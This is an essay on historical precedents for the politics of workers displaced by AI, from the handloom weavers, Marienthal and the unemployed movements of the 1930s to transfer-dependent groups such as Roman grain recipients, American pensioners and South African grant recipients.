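Machines can ruin one trade while making most other workers better off. Historians still dispute whether this happened in Britain before 1840. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, meaning what pay could buy, rose by only 12 per cent. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Allen argues that new technology made capital more valuable, so profits took a growing share of national income. Owners invested much of the profit, and by about 1850 had built up enough capital for wages to rise in line with output.

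Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the pause was smaller and that workers' share of national income hardly changed. Allen's own method should have given 39 per cent for the growth of output per worker, he says, and newer data give 38. He also disagrees with Allen about which prices to use. Labour's share of national income is

*(w / p) ÷ (Y / L)*

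where *w* is the average money wage, *p* is the price level of everything the country produces, *Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, which was mostly food. Crafts adjusted them for the prices of what the country produced, including a great deal of cotton cloth that was getting cheaper. If a manufacturer's cloth sold for less each year and he paid the same wages, a larger part of his income went to his workers, even though their pay bought no more bread.

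| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker | 46% | 38% |
| Growth in what pay could buy | 12% | 21% |
| Labour's share of national income | fell from 55% to 49% | rose from 57% to 59% |

On Crafts's figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from about 22 per cent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860. He seems right to measure labour's share using the prices of what the country produced. But workers lived on what their pay could buy, which lagged behind output on his figures too. The size of the gap depends on wage estimates that economic historians still dispute. Two other recent estimates put the rise in real wages over these sixty years at 35 and 46.5 per cent.

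None of these averages shows what happened to the displaced workers. Crafts thinks it is misguided to look to the industrial revolution for a precedent for traumatic labour-market shocks, but he accepts that mechanisation devastated handloom weavers and that threshing machines wiped out many labourers' winter earnings. Schneider has since added the much larger case of the hand spinners. Labour's share of income can hold steady while hundreds of thousands of people lose their living, provided enough others find better-paid work.

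### What the weavers gave to politics

Weavers were prominent in nearly every radical campaign of the period. Many of the men who set out from Manchester in March 1817 to petition the Prince Regent were weavers. Weaving villages sent thousands of people to Peterloo and later supported Chartism. Weavers also continued to break machines. In April 1826, during a severe slump, crowds in east Lancashire destroyed about a thousand power looms in four days.

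The weavers' weakness at work helps to explain their interest in politics. A coal miner could hurt his employer by striking, but a merchant whose weavers struck could often send the yarn to another village. Weavers won some strikes, but employers soon cut the rates again. The weavers needed a law that bound every employer, and when Parliament refused their petitions for one, they had a practical reason to want the vote. Factory workers later adopted the political programme that weavers and other artisans had helped to develop, and they had more power to pursue it.

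Weavers tried to build lasting unions too. They formed an association in Lancashire in 1799 and organised large strikes in 1808 and 1818, after which the courts jailed several leaders. But they were scattered across hundreds of villages, and anyone with a loom could take their work. As their pay fell, they could not afford regular subscriptions, which Calhoun considers essential to the unions that survived. The trade also stopped recruiting, so a handloom weavers' union would have had fewer potential members every year.

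Although the weavers shared a trade and lived in the same villages, they could not keep a union going while their pay and numbers fell. People displaced by AI might not have those advantages.

Weavers did eventually form strong unions in the factories. Power-loom weavers in Blackburn and nearby towns formed lasting associations in the 1850s, which joined together in 1884. Most of their members were women, and many were probably the daughters and granddaughters of handloom weavers. Unlike handloom weavers, they had steady wages to pay union subscriptions and could stop a mill by walking out.

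## Have unemployed people ever organised as unemployed people?

Unemployed people have organised on a large scale several times, most notably in Paris in 1848, in the United States and Britain in the 1930s, and in Argentina from 1996. These movements were exceptions, and there is good evidence that losing work usually makes people withdraw from politics. The handloom weavers could not keep a union going even while most of them still had some work. People with no work should find it harder, because they have no wages to pay subscriptions from and no employer to strike against.

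### The case for expecting nothing

Marx and Engels dismissed the lumpenproletariat, the very poor outside regular work, as a political force. In 1870 Engels called them the worst of all possible allies. Neither man counted ordinary laid-off workers among them. Marx hoped that unions would organise employed and unemployed workers together, but he did not expect the unemployed to build a movement of their own.

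*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933, provides the best-known evidence on what unemployment does to a community. Marienthal was an Austrian village of 1,486 people that had grown up around a textile factory. It had a strong labour movement, with its own library, theatre club and sports clubs. The factory closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. When the researchers arrived at the end of 1931, three-quarters of the 478 families were living on unemployment payments.

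The researchers kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, and collected time sheets, meal records, school essays and the accounts of local clubs. To gain people's trust, they gave away clothes, held a free medical clinic and taught dressmaking. They also hid and timed people crossing the main street. Men walked more slowly and stopped more often than women, who had also lost their factory jobs but still had households to run.

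| Marienthal | Change |
|---|---|
| Library loans, 1929 to 1931 | down 49% |
| Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper, 1927 to 1930 | down 60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party, 1927 to 1931 | down 33% |
| Members of the German nationalist athletic club, 1927 to 1931 | down 52% |
| Members of the socialist cremation society, 1927 to 1931 | up 19% |

Lack of money does not explain most of these falls. The library had stopped charging for loans, the clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing, and the newspaper had a reduced rate. A lighter socialist paper that cost more than twice as much lost only 27 per cent of its subscribers. The cremation society grew because it saved families the cost of a funeral. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while on benefits rose from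 nine in 1928 and 1929 to 28 in 1930 and 1931, and most of the later accusations were false.

Jahoda and colleagues classed 23 per cent of families as unbroken, those who still made plans and looked for work. They classed 70 per cent as resigned, those who kept their homes and children in good order but expected nothing from the future. The remaining 7 per cent were broken, either in despair or too apathetic to look after the household. These percentages are rough because the researchers knew a hundred families well, chosen as those who seemed to need help most, and assumed that the rest of the village divided between unbroken and resigned in the same ratio.

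The findings were awkward for the many Marxists who had expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. According to Clavey (2019), the study contributed to the debate among Austrian Marxists about what the working class could still become. But the study does not prove that unemployed people are bound to be passive. The Social Democrats won 80 per cent of the village's vote in 1929 and 79 per cent in 1932, so people had stopped taking part without changing sides. Sixty people had emigrated since 1930, most of them under forty, and they probably included some of the people most likely to organise. Poverty also mattered. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, compared with 19 to 25 in broken ones.

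The villagers also had nobody nearby to put pressure on. The factory was rubble, national law set the benefit rates, and a district commission decided how long emergency payments lasted. Officials could stop the benefits of anyone who earned anything, and they did this to one man who had earned a little by playing the mouth organ.

### Paris, June 1848

After the revolution of February 1848, the new French government set up the National Workshops, which paid unemployed men in Paris for public works such as levelling ground, and often paid them a smaller sum when there was no work. It also recruited young unemployed men into a full-time militia, the Mobile Guard. Marx put the Workshops at 100,000 men and the Guard at 24,000, although the Guard probably never had more than about 16,000.

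The Workshops gave unemployed men an organisation they could not have paid for themselves. Members belonged to squads and brigades, elected their lower officers, and met regularly to work and collect their pay. The pay also helped men who still had jobs. In a security briefing to the government in May, the head of the Paris police reported that hatters earning seven or eight francs a day were going on strike and planned to enrol in the Workshops while they were out.

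The government first moved to close the Workshops on 24 May. Their director, Émile Thomas, refused to carry out the order, so ministers had him arrested and taken to Bordeaux. Crowds protested for days, and the government waited. In June it tried again on the same terms, which required younger men to join the army and men who had lived in Paris for less than six months to leave. On 22 June the minister of public works told a delegation from the Workshops that workers who refused to go to the provinces would be sent by force. Barricades went up the next day. The army, the National Guard and the Mobile Guard took four days to defeat the rising, and the authorities arrested more than 11,000 people.

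Ayling argues in *Choosing June* (2021) that some officials closed the Workshops because they wanted this fight before the radicals were ready for it. A former minister reportedly admitted this, but the report comes from someone else's memoir, published decades later. The police reports are more reliable evidence, and they show that the government knew closing the Workshops would probably cause a revolt.

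Marx thought class decided which side men fought on. He wrote that the proletariat fought on the barricades, and that the government beat it with a Mobile Guard recruited largely from the lumpenproletariat. Traugott (2002), in *Armies of the Poor*, checked this against the Guard's records and found that its members came from much the same skilled trades as the insurgents but were younger. He concludes that organisation decided which side men fought on. The Guards lived in barracks, cut off from their neighbours, under officers who stayed loyal to the government. The men in the Workshops had also been loyal at first, but ministers lost their influence over them by removing Thomas and threatening everyone's pay.

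Lees and Tilly (1972), in *The People of June, 1848*, examined who took part in the rising. Ayling reports that they were more sympathetic to Marx and thought he was essentially right that two classes were fighting. But they too rejected his description of the Mobile Guard. They thought its members were mainly the poorer and more often unemployed men in the better trades. On either account, men with similar skills and troubles shot at each other because the state had put them in different organisations four months earlier.

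The rising won nothing, and the Workshops closed. The rising had also depended on more than the Workshops. The best-known radicals had been in prison since May, and *Defending Livelihoods and Neighbourhoods* (Barry, 1996) finds that local leaders emerged through both the Workshops and the National Guard, which had recently opened its ranks to workers. People mostly fought in and for their own neighbourhoods.

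### The United States in the 1930s

In October 1929 about 429,000 Americans were unemployed. Three months later there were four million, and by March 1933 at least twelve million. The standard account of how they organised is *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter from the 1977 book *Poor People's Movements* by the political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward. Piven and Cloward (2009) write that most people at first suffered quietly and blamed themselves. Nearly two-thirds of the families who applied for relief around San Francisco in 1932 had waited a year or more after the main earner lost a job. Shame weakened as whole neighbourhoods lost their work, because it became hard to believe that everyone on the street had failed personally.

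Communists began setting up Unemployed Councils in the winter of 1929–30, and Socialists and other radicals soon founded rival groups. In Chicago the councils rented halls where men who were tired of looking for work could sit and talk. When someone brought news of an eviction, the men marched to the address, gathering a crowd on the way, and carried the furniture back inside. After one such protest in August 1931 left three people dead, the mayor suspended evictions.

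The councils used similar methods to get money. A crowd would take a refused applicant back to the relief office and stay until officials paid or the police arrived. Officials had few fixed rules and often gave in. Observers at five New York relief offices recorded 196 demands by unemployed groups over thirty days, and officials granted 107 of them. When Chicago halved its relief payments in 1932, about 25,000 people marched through the city centre, and the authorities borrowed money to reverse the cut.

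People came to the councils mainly for this kind of help, and many left once they got it, but the organisers had larger aims. According to *The Chicago Unemployed Movement’s Protests for Food and Housing*, Communist speakers also talked to the unemployed about distant causes such as the Italian invasion of Ethiopia, because the party hoped to unite all workers' movements into one.

Relief on this scale nearly bankrupted many cities, so mayors and even bankers began to ask Washington for help. Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency in November 1932, and in May 1933 Congress approved $500 million for grants to the states. By the winter of 1934 about 20 million people were receiving relief. The average monthly payment to a family rose from $15.15 in May 1933 to $29.33 two years later.

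Relief officials then learned to manage the protesters. New York limited delegations to between three and five people, allowed them only one meeting a fortnight, and forbade staff to give out relief while a delegation was in the building. Chicago still took individual complaints at its relief stations but sent delegations to a separate office far away. Officials also offered the organisers jobs, and the two top leaders of the Socialist group in Chicago accepted.

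Most of the rival groups merged in 1936 into the Workers' Alliance of America, which claimed 600,000 members by the end of that year. Its leaders lobbied Congress and wrote respectful letters to the president, with little effect. Roosevelt had replaced federal relief payments with public jobs, but at their peak these employed only about one in four of the unemployed. Some states refused relief to anyone fit to work, and New Jersey issued begging licences. The alliance's chairman, David Lasser, took a job with the public works agency in 1940, and the alliance dissolved a year later, when war production was putting its members back to work.

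### Britain and the cuts of 1935

Britain's National Unemployed Workers' Movement lasted much longer, from 1921 to the outbreak of war in 1939. Its leader, Wal Hannington, was a Communist toolmaker, and many of its other organisers had been union representatives in engineering factories during the First World War. The movement claimed about 100,000 members at its peak, when nearly three million people were out of work. The Labour Party and the main unions kept their distance because Communists led it.

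The movement is best remembered for its hunger marches to London. In 1932 the marchers brought a petition with about a million signatures against the means test, under which officials could cut a man's benefit because his children were earning. The police seized the petition before it reached Parliament. Day to day, the movement's branches represented people at benefit tribunals, which gave members a reason to keep paying their penny a week.

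In January 1935 a new national board took over payments to the long-term unemployed and introduced a single scale for the whole country. The government had said most people would gain, but many families had their payments cut. Protests spread quickly, above all in south Wales, where perhaps 300,000 people marched on 3 February. The next day a crowd led by women wrecked the board's office in Merthyr Tydfil. On 5 February the government announced that everyone would receive the old rate or the new one, whichever was higher. It waited until late 1936 to bring in another scale, which was more generous and was phased in over many months.

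Others helped the unemployed win this. Employed miners, chapel congregations and shopkeepers had marched with them in Wales, and with an election due within two years, government MPs from industrial towns were complaining about the cuts. The board had also helped the protesters by mistake when it replaced hundreds of local scales with one, which gave people all over the country the same grievance on the same day.

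### Argentina's piqueteros

In June 1996 people in the Patagonian oil towns of Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul blocked the roads for about a week. The state oil company, which had been the main employer in both towns, had cut its national workforce from about 50,000 to fewer than 10,000 after the government privatised it. A judge arrived with armed police to clear the road, found a crowd of up to 20,000 people, and withdrew. The provincial governor then came and signed an agreement promising jobs and aid.

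People called the protesters piqueteros, after their pickets. The research firm Nueva Mayoría counted 140 roadblocks across Argentina in 1997 and 2,336 in 2002. A roadblock let people without jobs do something close to striking, because it stopped goods and commuters. The best organised groups grew up in the suburbs of Buenos Aires, where many leaders had experience in unions, left-wing parties or campaigns to occupy land for housing.

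Governments usually ended a roadblock by offering places on temporary work schemes, and they often let the piquetero groups decide who got them. The groups favoured people who turned up to later roadblocks, and had them run soup kitchens, bakeries and workshops. In 2002, when about one worker in five was unemployed, the government created a benefit of 150 pesos a month for unemployed heads of household. It soon reached about two million people, and piquetero groups managed perhaps a tenth of the places.

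In June 2002 police shot dead two young activists at a protest near Buenos Aires, and the president responded to the outcry by calling an early election. His successor, Néstor Kirchner, gave several piquetero leaders government posts. Unemployment fell below 10 per cent by 2007 and roadblocks became rarer, but the groups survived. Many members had found only casual work, so some groups began to organise street sellers and waste collectors. Groups also continued to manage benefits for years. Javier Milei's government, which took office in December 2023, ended that role and threatened to stop the benefits of anyone who blocked a road.

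### Did disorder win more than organisation?

Piven and Cloward argue that unemployed people in the United States won relief by causing disorder when politicians were frightened and divided. They argue that the leaders of the unemployed then wasted the opportunity by building a national organisation, which took the most active people out of the relief offices and into meetings with officials. Phenomenal World (2020), introducing an interview with Piven, describes the argument as controversial well beyond the organisations that their book criticised.

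The timing fits at local level, where officials often gave relief within hours or days of a crowd's arrival, and it is hard to see what else could have changed their minds. The decline is harder to explain this way. Chicago barred delegations from its relief stations in January 1933, two years before the Workers' Alliance existed, so the alliance cannot have caused that ban. Business was also improving by 1935, and the cities were no longer close to bankruptcy, so relief might have shrunk even if the leaders had kept protesting in the streets.

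Disorder also needed organisers. Communists found the halls, printed the leaflets and stood at the front when the police charged. Piven and Cloward accept this. They object to large membership bodies with dues and constitutions, not to small groups of agitators. But the British movement had dues, branches and a national headquarters, and it was still organising marches and protests in the late 1930s. The piqueteros blocked roads more often as their organisations grew, because the benefits these organisations managed gave people a reason to attend. The British government offered leaders of the unemployed almost nothing, while Roosevelt and Kirchner offered them jobs and a hearing in their countries. Friendly governments seem to have done more to end disruption than formal membership did.

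Disruption can also provoke a reaction. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of the book in the magazine *Dissent*, points out that Congress responded to the largest strike wave in American history by passing the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions. The reaction was bloodier in Paris in June 1848, where the unemployed caused more disorder than any American crowd of the 1930s and lost everything they had, because the government was willing to use the army and had enough loyal troops. Piven and Cloward are probably right that disruption won most of the concessions in the early 1930s, but it worked on officials who had the money to give way and some reason to fear the voters.

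### Offices, roads and members who left

Each of these movements found somewhere other than a factory to meet: the Workshops in Paris, the rented halls in Chicago, the branch room in a Welsh mining town, the soup kitchen outside Buenos Aires. Most of the organisers had learned their methods in unions or parties, so the unemployed were drawing on a labour movement that people with jobs had built. A movement that began after unions had withered would have fewer experienced organisers.

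They could also confront officials in person. Relief officials in Chicago could hand over a food basket on the spot, and a governor in Patagonia could sign an agreement at the roadside. People displaced by AI might instead receive their money from a national computer system under fixed rules. They would have no local office to occupy and no official with the discretion to give way, which would make them more like the villagers of Marienthal. But a national system can also cut everyone's income at once, and the protests of 1935 suggest that such a cut could lead people to organise.

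The movements that survived their first defeat all struggled most with keeping members. People joined to get through a bad period, and the best organisers were often among the first to find work. If AI made jobs permanently scarce, fewer members would leave. The closest precedent is the piqueteros, whose groups lasted longest because many of their members never got back the kind of job they had lost.

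## What politics do people have who live on transfers?

The unemployed movements of the 1930s fought for relief that began small and ended when work came back. Other groups have lived partly or wholly on transfers for much longer. Roman citizens received free grain for centuries, American pensioners have drawn Social Security since 1940, and about two in five South Africans now receive a state grant. Some could punish a politician who threatened their payments, while others depended on a ruler's goodwill. The difference came more from who controlled the money and what recipients could do to defend their income than from how much they received.

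### Free grain in Rome

In 123 BC the Roman politician Gaius Gracchus passed a law that let citizens living in the city buy a monthly ration of grain below the market price. Publius Clodius made the ration free in 58 BC. It went to adult male citizens, including freed slaves, whether or not they were poor. Julius Caesar cut the number of recipients from 320,000 to 150,000, and under the first emperor, Augustus, it settled at around 200,000 in a city of perhaps a million people.

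Each man received about 33 kilograms of wheat a month, more than he could eat but less than a family needed. He also needed money for rent, oil and clothes, so most recipients must have worked, many of them on building sites or at the docks. The poet Juvenal complained that the Roman people now cared only about bread and circuses, which has given them a reputation for idleness they probably did not deserve.

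Juvenal's claim about politics was better supported. He compared these people with ancestors whose votes had decided who commanded armies. In AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the people to the Senate, so citizens lost their most important vote while still receiving grain.

They could still riot. During a shortage in 22 BC, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. He refused the title but took charge of the grain supply. In AD 51 people in the Forum pelted the emperor Claudius with crusts, and he later insured grain merchants against losses in storms. In AD 190 a crowd angry about a shortage forced the emperor Commodus to have his chief minister killed. Augustus reportedly wanted to abolish free grain but decided against it because he expected some later politician to bring it back to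 win popularity.

Crowds therefore had real influence over food but rarely over anything else. The emperor controlled the supply, which came largely from taxes and rents in Egypt and north Africa, and recipients could not protect it at its source. After the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, Rome lost its African grain and the rations dwindled. Constantinople also handed out free bread until 618, when the Persians were conquering Egypt.

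### Were tied tenants the first permanent underclass?

One argument about AI is that the coloni, the tenant farmers of the later Roman empire, are a better precedent for a permanent underclass than factory workers are, because factory workers could strike and soon won concessions. On this account, big estates worked by slaves drove free smallholders into debt and dependence. The emperors Diocletian and Constantine then tied them to the land by law, and by about 600 their descendants were much like medieval serfs.

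Parts of this account are well founded. In 332 Constantine ordered anyone sheltering another landowner's colonus, or tenant farmer, to send him back and pay his tax for the time he had been away. He also allowed landowners to chain tenants planning to run away. Specialists disagree about most of the rest. No surviving law of Diocletian ties tenants to the land, but in 1958 the historian A. H. M. Jones inferred that Diocletian's tax census had done so, because it registered country people where they lived. In 1982 Jean-Michel Carrié called the colonate, as a single institution, something of a historians' myth. He argued that the laws dealt with who owed tax and where, and did not turn free tenants into serfs.

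Carrié's reading fits the early laws better than the later ones. In 393 the emperor Theodosius abolished the poll tax in Thrace but kept the tenants there bound, calling them slaves of the land they were born on. Collecting tax could no longer have been the only reason to bind them. The link to medieval serfdom is weaker still. The historian Chris Wickham argues that when the Roman tax system broke down in the west, landowners became poorer and many peasants had more independence for several centuries. If so, lords had to impose serfdom again later rather than simply inheriting it.

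The larger problem with treating the coloni as a precedent for people displaced by AI is that they did not live on transfers. They grew the food and paid the rent and taxes that supported everyone else, and emperors tied them down because their labour was valuable and they might take it elsewhere. A government has no reason to stop people from leaving work that nobody needs done. The coloni are more useful as a warning about registers. Officials listed them to make tax easier to collect, and within a few generations their listed status had become hereditary.

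### How a pension made a constituency

Old people were the least politically active age group in the United States in the 1950s, when Social Security, the federal pension programme, was small and covered only some of them. By the early 1980s they voted, gave to campaigns and contacted officials more than any other age group. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that the programme did much to cause this. She explains that a steady pension gave people the time and money for politics and a stake in what the government did. It also gave very different people a common identity, which parties and lobby groups could appeal to.

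| United States, 1996 | Gave money to a campaign |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 12% |
| Aged 35 to 64 | 9% |
| Under 35 | 3% |

In the same 1996 survey, people over 65 were 27 per cent more likely to vote than those under 35. The gap persisted in 2018, when, according to Holbein and Hillygus's *The Puzzle of Low Youth Turnout*, people under 30 were nearly 22 per cent of the voting-age population but only 13 per cent of voters.

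Age differences alone cannot show that pensions caused the change, because later generations of pensioners were also healthier and better educated. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) therefore compared richer and poorer pensioners. Richer Americans are usually more active in politics, whatever the issue. But the poorest two-fifths of pensioners got more than 80 per cent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18 per cent. If dependence on the programme made people active, poorer pensioners should be more active than richer ones on Social Security issues.

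The usual tendency for richer people to participate more in politics was reversed most clearly for complaints to officials about Social Security, which became less common as income rose. Voting and giving money with the programme in mind were most common among pensioners on moderate incomes and less common among richer ones. Parties contributed to this pattern by contacting poor pensioners as often as rich ones, which they did not do with younger people. However, only 235 pensioners answered these questions, and the results imply that perhaps fifteen had complained to an official. Campbell predicted the reversal, but the survey is too small to establish how strong it is.

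Old people had also organised before they had a pension to defend. In 1933 a Californian doctor, Francis Townsend, proposed paying $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within thirty days. Townsend clubs had about two million members by 1936, four years before the first monthly Social Security payment. So Social Security cannot have created old people's politics from nothing, but it probably made that politics permanent, since the pensioner vote outlasted the Townsend clubs.

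Pensioners have defended their income well. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting payments to people who retired early. Pensioners flooded Congress with letters, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the cuts. In 2005 they helped to defeat George W. Bush's plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts. But they lost some ground in 1983, when Congress delayed an increase for inflation by six months and raised the future pension age from 65 to 67. The higher age applied only to people who were then about 45 or younger, so most of the cost fell on future pensioners.

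Recipients of welfare, the American programme for poor families, depended on the government just as heavily but had no such success. In *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the first chapter of her 2003 book, Campbell blames the programme's design. Applicants had to answer personal questions from a caseworker, who seemed to have great discretion over whether they were paid. Many concluded that making demands on the government was pointless, and they took part in politics even less than others with similar incomes and education. Pensioners, by contrast, had paid a special tax during their working lives and believed they had earned their pensions. In 1996 Congress ended the legal entitlement to welfare.

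### Oil money and consent

In several Gulf monarchies, the state supports most citizens through public jobs, cheap housing and subsidised fuel, paid for mainly by selling oil. Political scientists call a government that relies on income from abroad a rentier state. They argue that rulers who do not need to tax their citizens do not need their consent either, and *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes three ways this could happen. People who pay little tax may not demand a say in how the government spends its money. The government can also buy off discontent. Finally, it can use its wealth to prevent independent groups from forming, which would stop a class from organising.

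Scholars of the region doubt parts of this. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but hardly ever to demands for representation. Specialists also disagree about whether rulers set out to destroy independent groups or crowded them out by accident.

Ross tested the general claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's score five years earlier. For every percentage point of national income that came from fuel exports, a country's score five years later was about 0.035 points lower. Kuwait's fuel exports equalled about 46 per cent of its national income, so its expected score was about 1.6 points lower than that of a similar country with no oil. But Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant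 when he compared each country only with its own past.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on this kind of comparison. In 2011 they published an analysis of data going back to 1800 and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely on oil. Most of the 53 resource-dependent countries they followed became more democratic over time.

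Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that the 53 countries needed to be compared with countries without oil, which had moved towards democracy further and faster. They also argued that data from most of the two centuries could not be used to study oil-funded governments. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then took over their oil industries. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it.

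This answers Haber and Menaldo well and fits the theory, which is about money the state controls. But the theory may apply to fewer countries than Ross first thought. Smith and Waldner find in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil producers in Latin America became democratic after 1980 while those in the Middle East did not. They argue that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, some of which might not have survived as separate states without oil. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which began pumping it in 2019. The safest conclusion is that oil money helps existing autocracies last but does not usually turn democracies into autocracies.

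Citizens of the Gulf monarchies can sometimes raise their income by frightening their rulers. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect a ruler to make such an offer when threatened and withdraw it later. In 2020, after the oil price collapsed, the Saudi government tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent and stopped a monthly allowance for state employees. Saudis had no vote on either change. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament that regularly pressed for higher payments, but the emir suspended it in 2024.

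These citizens are also a privileged group, as the Romans on the grain list were. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have no claim to the citizens' benefits. The two groups have little common interest as employees, because citizens live largely on the benefits of their status, which they would have to share with the foreigners.

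### Grants and joblessness in South Africa

South Africa is probably the closest existing case to a society with a displaced class, because it has mass long-term unemployment, a large system of transfers and free elections. SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026) gives an official unemployment rate of 33.7 per cent, or 8.6 million people. Another 3.7 million had given up looking for work. Among people aged 15 to 34 in the labour force, 47.3 per cent were unemployed.

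According to Damons's *South Africa* (2026), about 26.2 million people in the country now receive a grant, or 40 per cent of the population, compared with 12 million twenty years ago. Yet grants still take 11.2 per cent of government spending, the same share as then. Most of the money is for people the state does not expect to work. SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026) lists monthly payments of R2,400 for old people and disabled people and R580 for a child. An unemployed adult can get only the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370, which is less than half the official food poverty line.

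The distress grant has been much less secure than the old-age pension. The government introduced it in 2020 as a temporary response to Covid and let it lapse in April 2021. That July, more than 300 people died in riots and looting after the former president Jacob Zuma was jailed. The government brought the grant back within weeks and has extended it repeatedly since. Hunger was not the only cause of the riots, but the timing suggests that disorder helped win aid, as it had in Chicago in the 1930s. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced in early 2026 that the grant would become permanent, but GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) reports that in October the finance minister extended it for only one more year and did not mention the promise.

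Even people who qualify may not receive the money. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that R3.1 billion meant for the distress grant went unspent in the last financial year and that the government still owed it to recipients. The constitution gives South Africans a right to social assistance, within the state's available resources, so they can go to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, and struck down several rules that kept eligible people out. The government appealed.

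The sociologist Jeremy Seekings and the economist Nicoli Nattrass argued in a 2005 book that some of South Africa's long-term unemployed form an underclass. South Africans usually find jobs through relatives and friends who have work, so people in households without a worker have little chance of getting a job. They define this group by its prospects and do not claim that its members think of themselves as a class. They argue that unions and employers bargain over wages and labour law, while the unemployed have almost no organised influence. In Katznelson's terms, this underclass has an economic position but has not developed collective action.

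Families help to explain why. Many jobless adults live with a grandmother and share her pension, so in practice their income depends on staying on good terms with her. Disputes about money are then family quarrels, which give them no obvious reason to join with jobless people in other households.

In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), the anthropologist James Ferguson sees the beginnings of a different politics among campaigners in southern Africa who ask for cash as a "rightful share" of their country's wealth. On this view, people who own a country's minerals in common are entitled to an income from them, just as shareholders are entitled to a dividend. They don't have to show that they are needy or looking for work. This gives people without jobs a claim that does not depend on their labour, an idea that neither the Chartists nor the unemployed movements of the 1930s had worked out so clearly.

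So far it is mostly an argument made by campaigners and scholars. South Africa still tests the incomes of people who apply for the distress grant, and ministers want to link it to training and job searches. Recipients have not become a dependable voting bloc either. The African National Congress, which had governed since 1994 and built most of the grant system, lost its majority in 2024. People who live on grants evidently felt free to vote against it but did not unite behind another party.

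### Strength and dependence

Transfers made people politically stronger where they could vote out a government that cut their payments. Romans under the emperors and citizens of Saudi Arabia could get more money by causing trouble or seeming likely to, but they had no way to keep the payments once the ruler was safe or had run out of money. The vote alone is not enough. South Africa's unemployed can vote, but they receive less than a sixth of what the country's pensioners get.

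Alaska's experience suggests that a transfer needs legal protection as well as popular support. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 1999 more than four in five voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's highest court later ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. Walker became unpopular and dropped out of the next election. His successor had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has kept paying less than the old formula would give. Social Security has been safer because a permanent law sets each person's pension and a separate tax pays for it, so politicians have to change the law in public to cut it.

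American pensioners also benefited because almost everyone expects to grow old, which gave younger voters a reason to protect the programme. Pensioners did not leave the group by finding a job, either. A payment to every citizen might give people displaced by AI similar protection, because people with jobs would defend it too, but it would not mark the displaced out as a group. A benefit only for people who had lost their work to AI would give them a common status and grievance, as the Poor Law did, but would leave them to defend their income largely by themselves.

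## What happened to industrial workers' politics when the factories closed?

When factories and mines began to close in large numbers in the 1970s, their workers had unions, parties and generations of shared habits to draw on, much more than most other groups who have lived without wages. The old industrial towns of the United States and Britain were therefore a likely place for a displaced class to form, but none did. Some of these towns later turned to the radical right, meaning parties that combine hostility to immigration with attacks on the political establishment. The voters who turned often still had jobs.

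The anthropologist Christine Walley reports in *Robots as Symbols and Anxiety Over Work Loss* that the United States lost nearly 7 million manufacturing jobs between 1980 and 2014, more than a third of the total. American union membership fell from 35 per cent of the workforce in 1954 to 10.3 per cent in 2019. Britain had about 7 million manufacturing jobs in the late 1970s and has about 2.6 million now, and its unions have lost more than half of the 13 million members they had in 1979. More than 200,000 people still worked in British collieries in 1980, but the last deep coal mine closed in 2015.

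Most laid-off workers found other jobs, but many never earned as much again. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s. Six years later, they were still earning about 25 per cent less than if they had kept those jobs. A later British study of workers whose firms had closed found annual income losses of 18 to 35 per cent over the first five years, mostly because of time out of work.

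### What closed along with the steel mill

In March 1980 Wisconsin Steel, a mill in Southeast Chicago, shut without notice. About 3,400 people lost their jobs, including Walley's father, Chuck. Chicago Public Library's *The Deindustrialization of Chicago's Southeast Side* records that their final pay cheques were worthless, and that workers did not apply for unemployment benefits because they thought the mill would reopen. It never reopened, and the area's other mills closed over the following years. At one point local unemployment reached 40 per cent.

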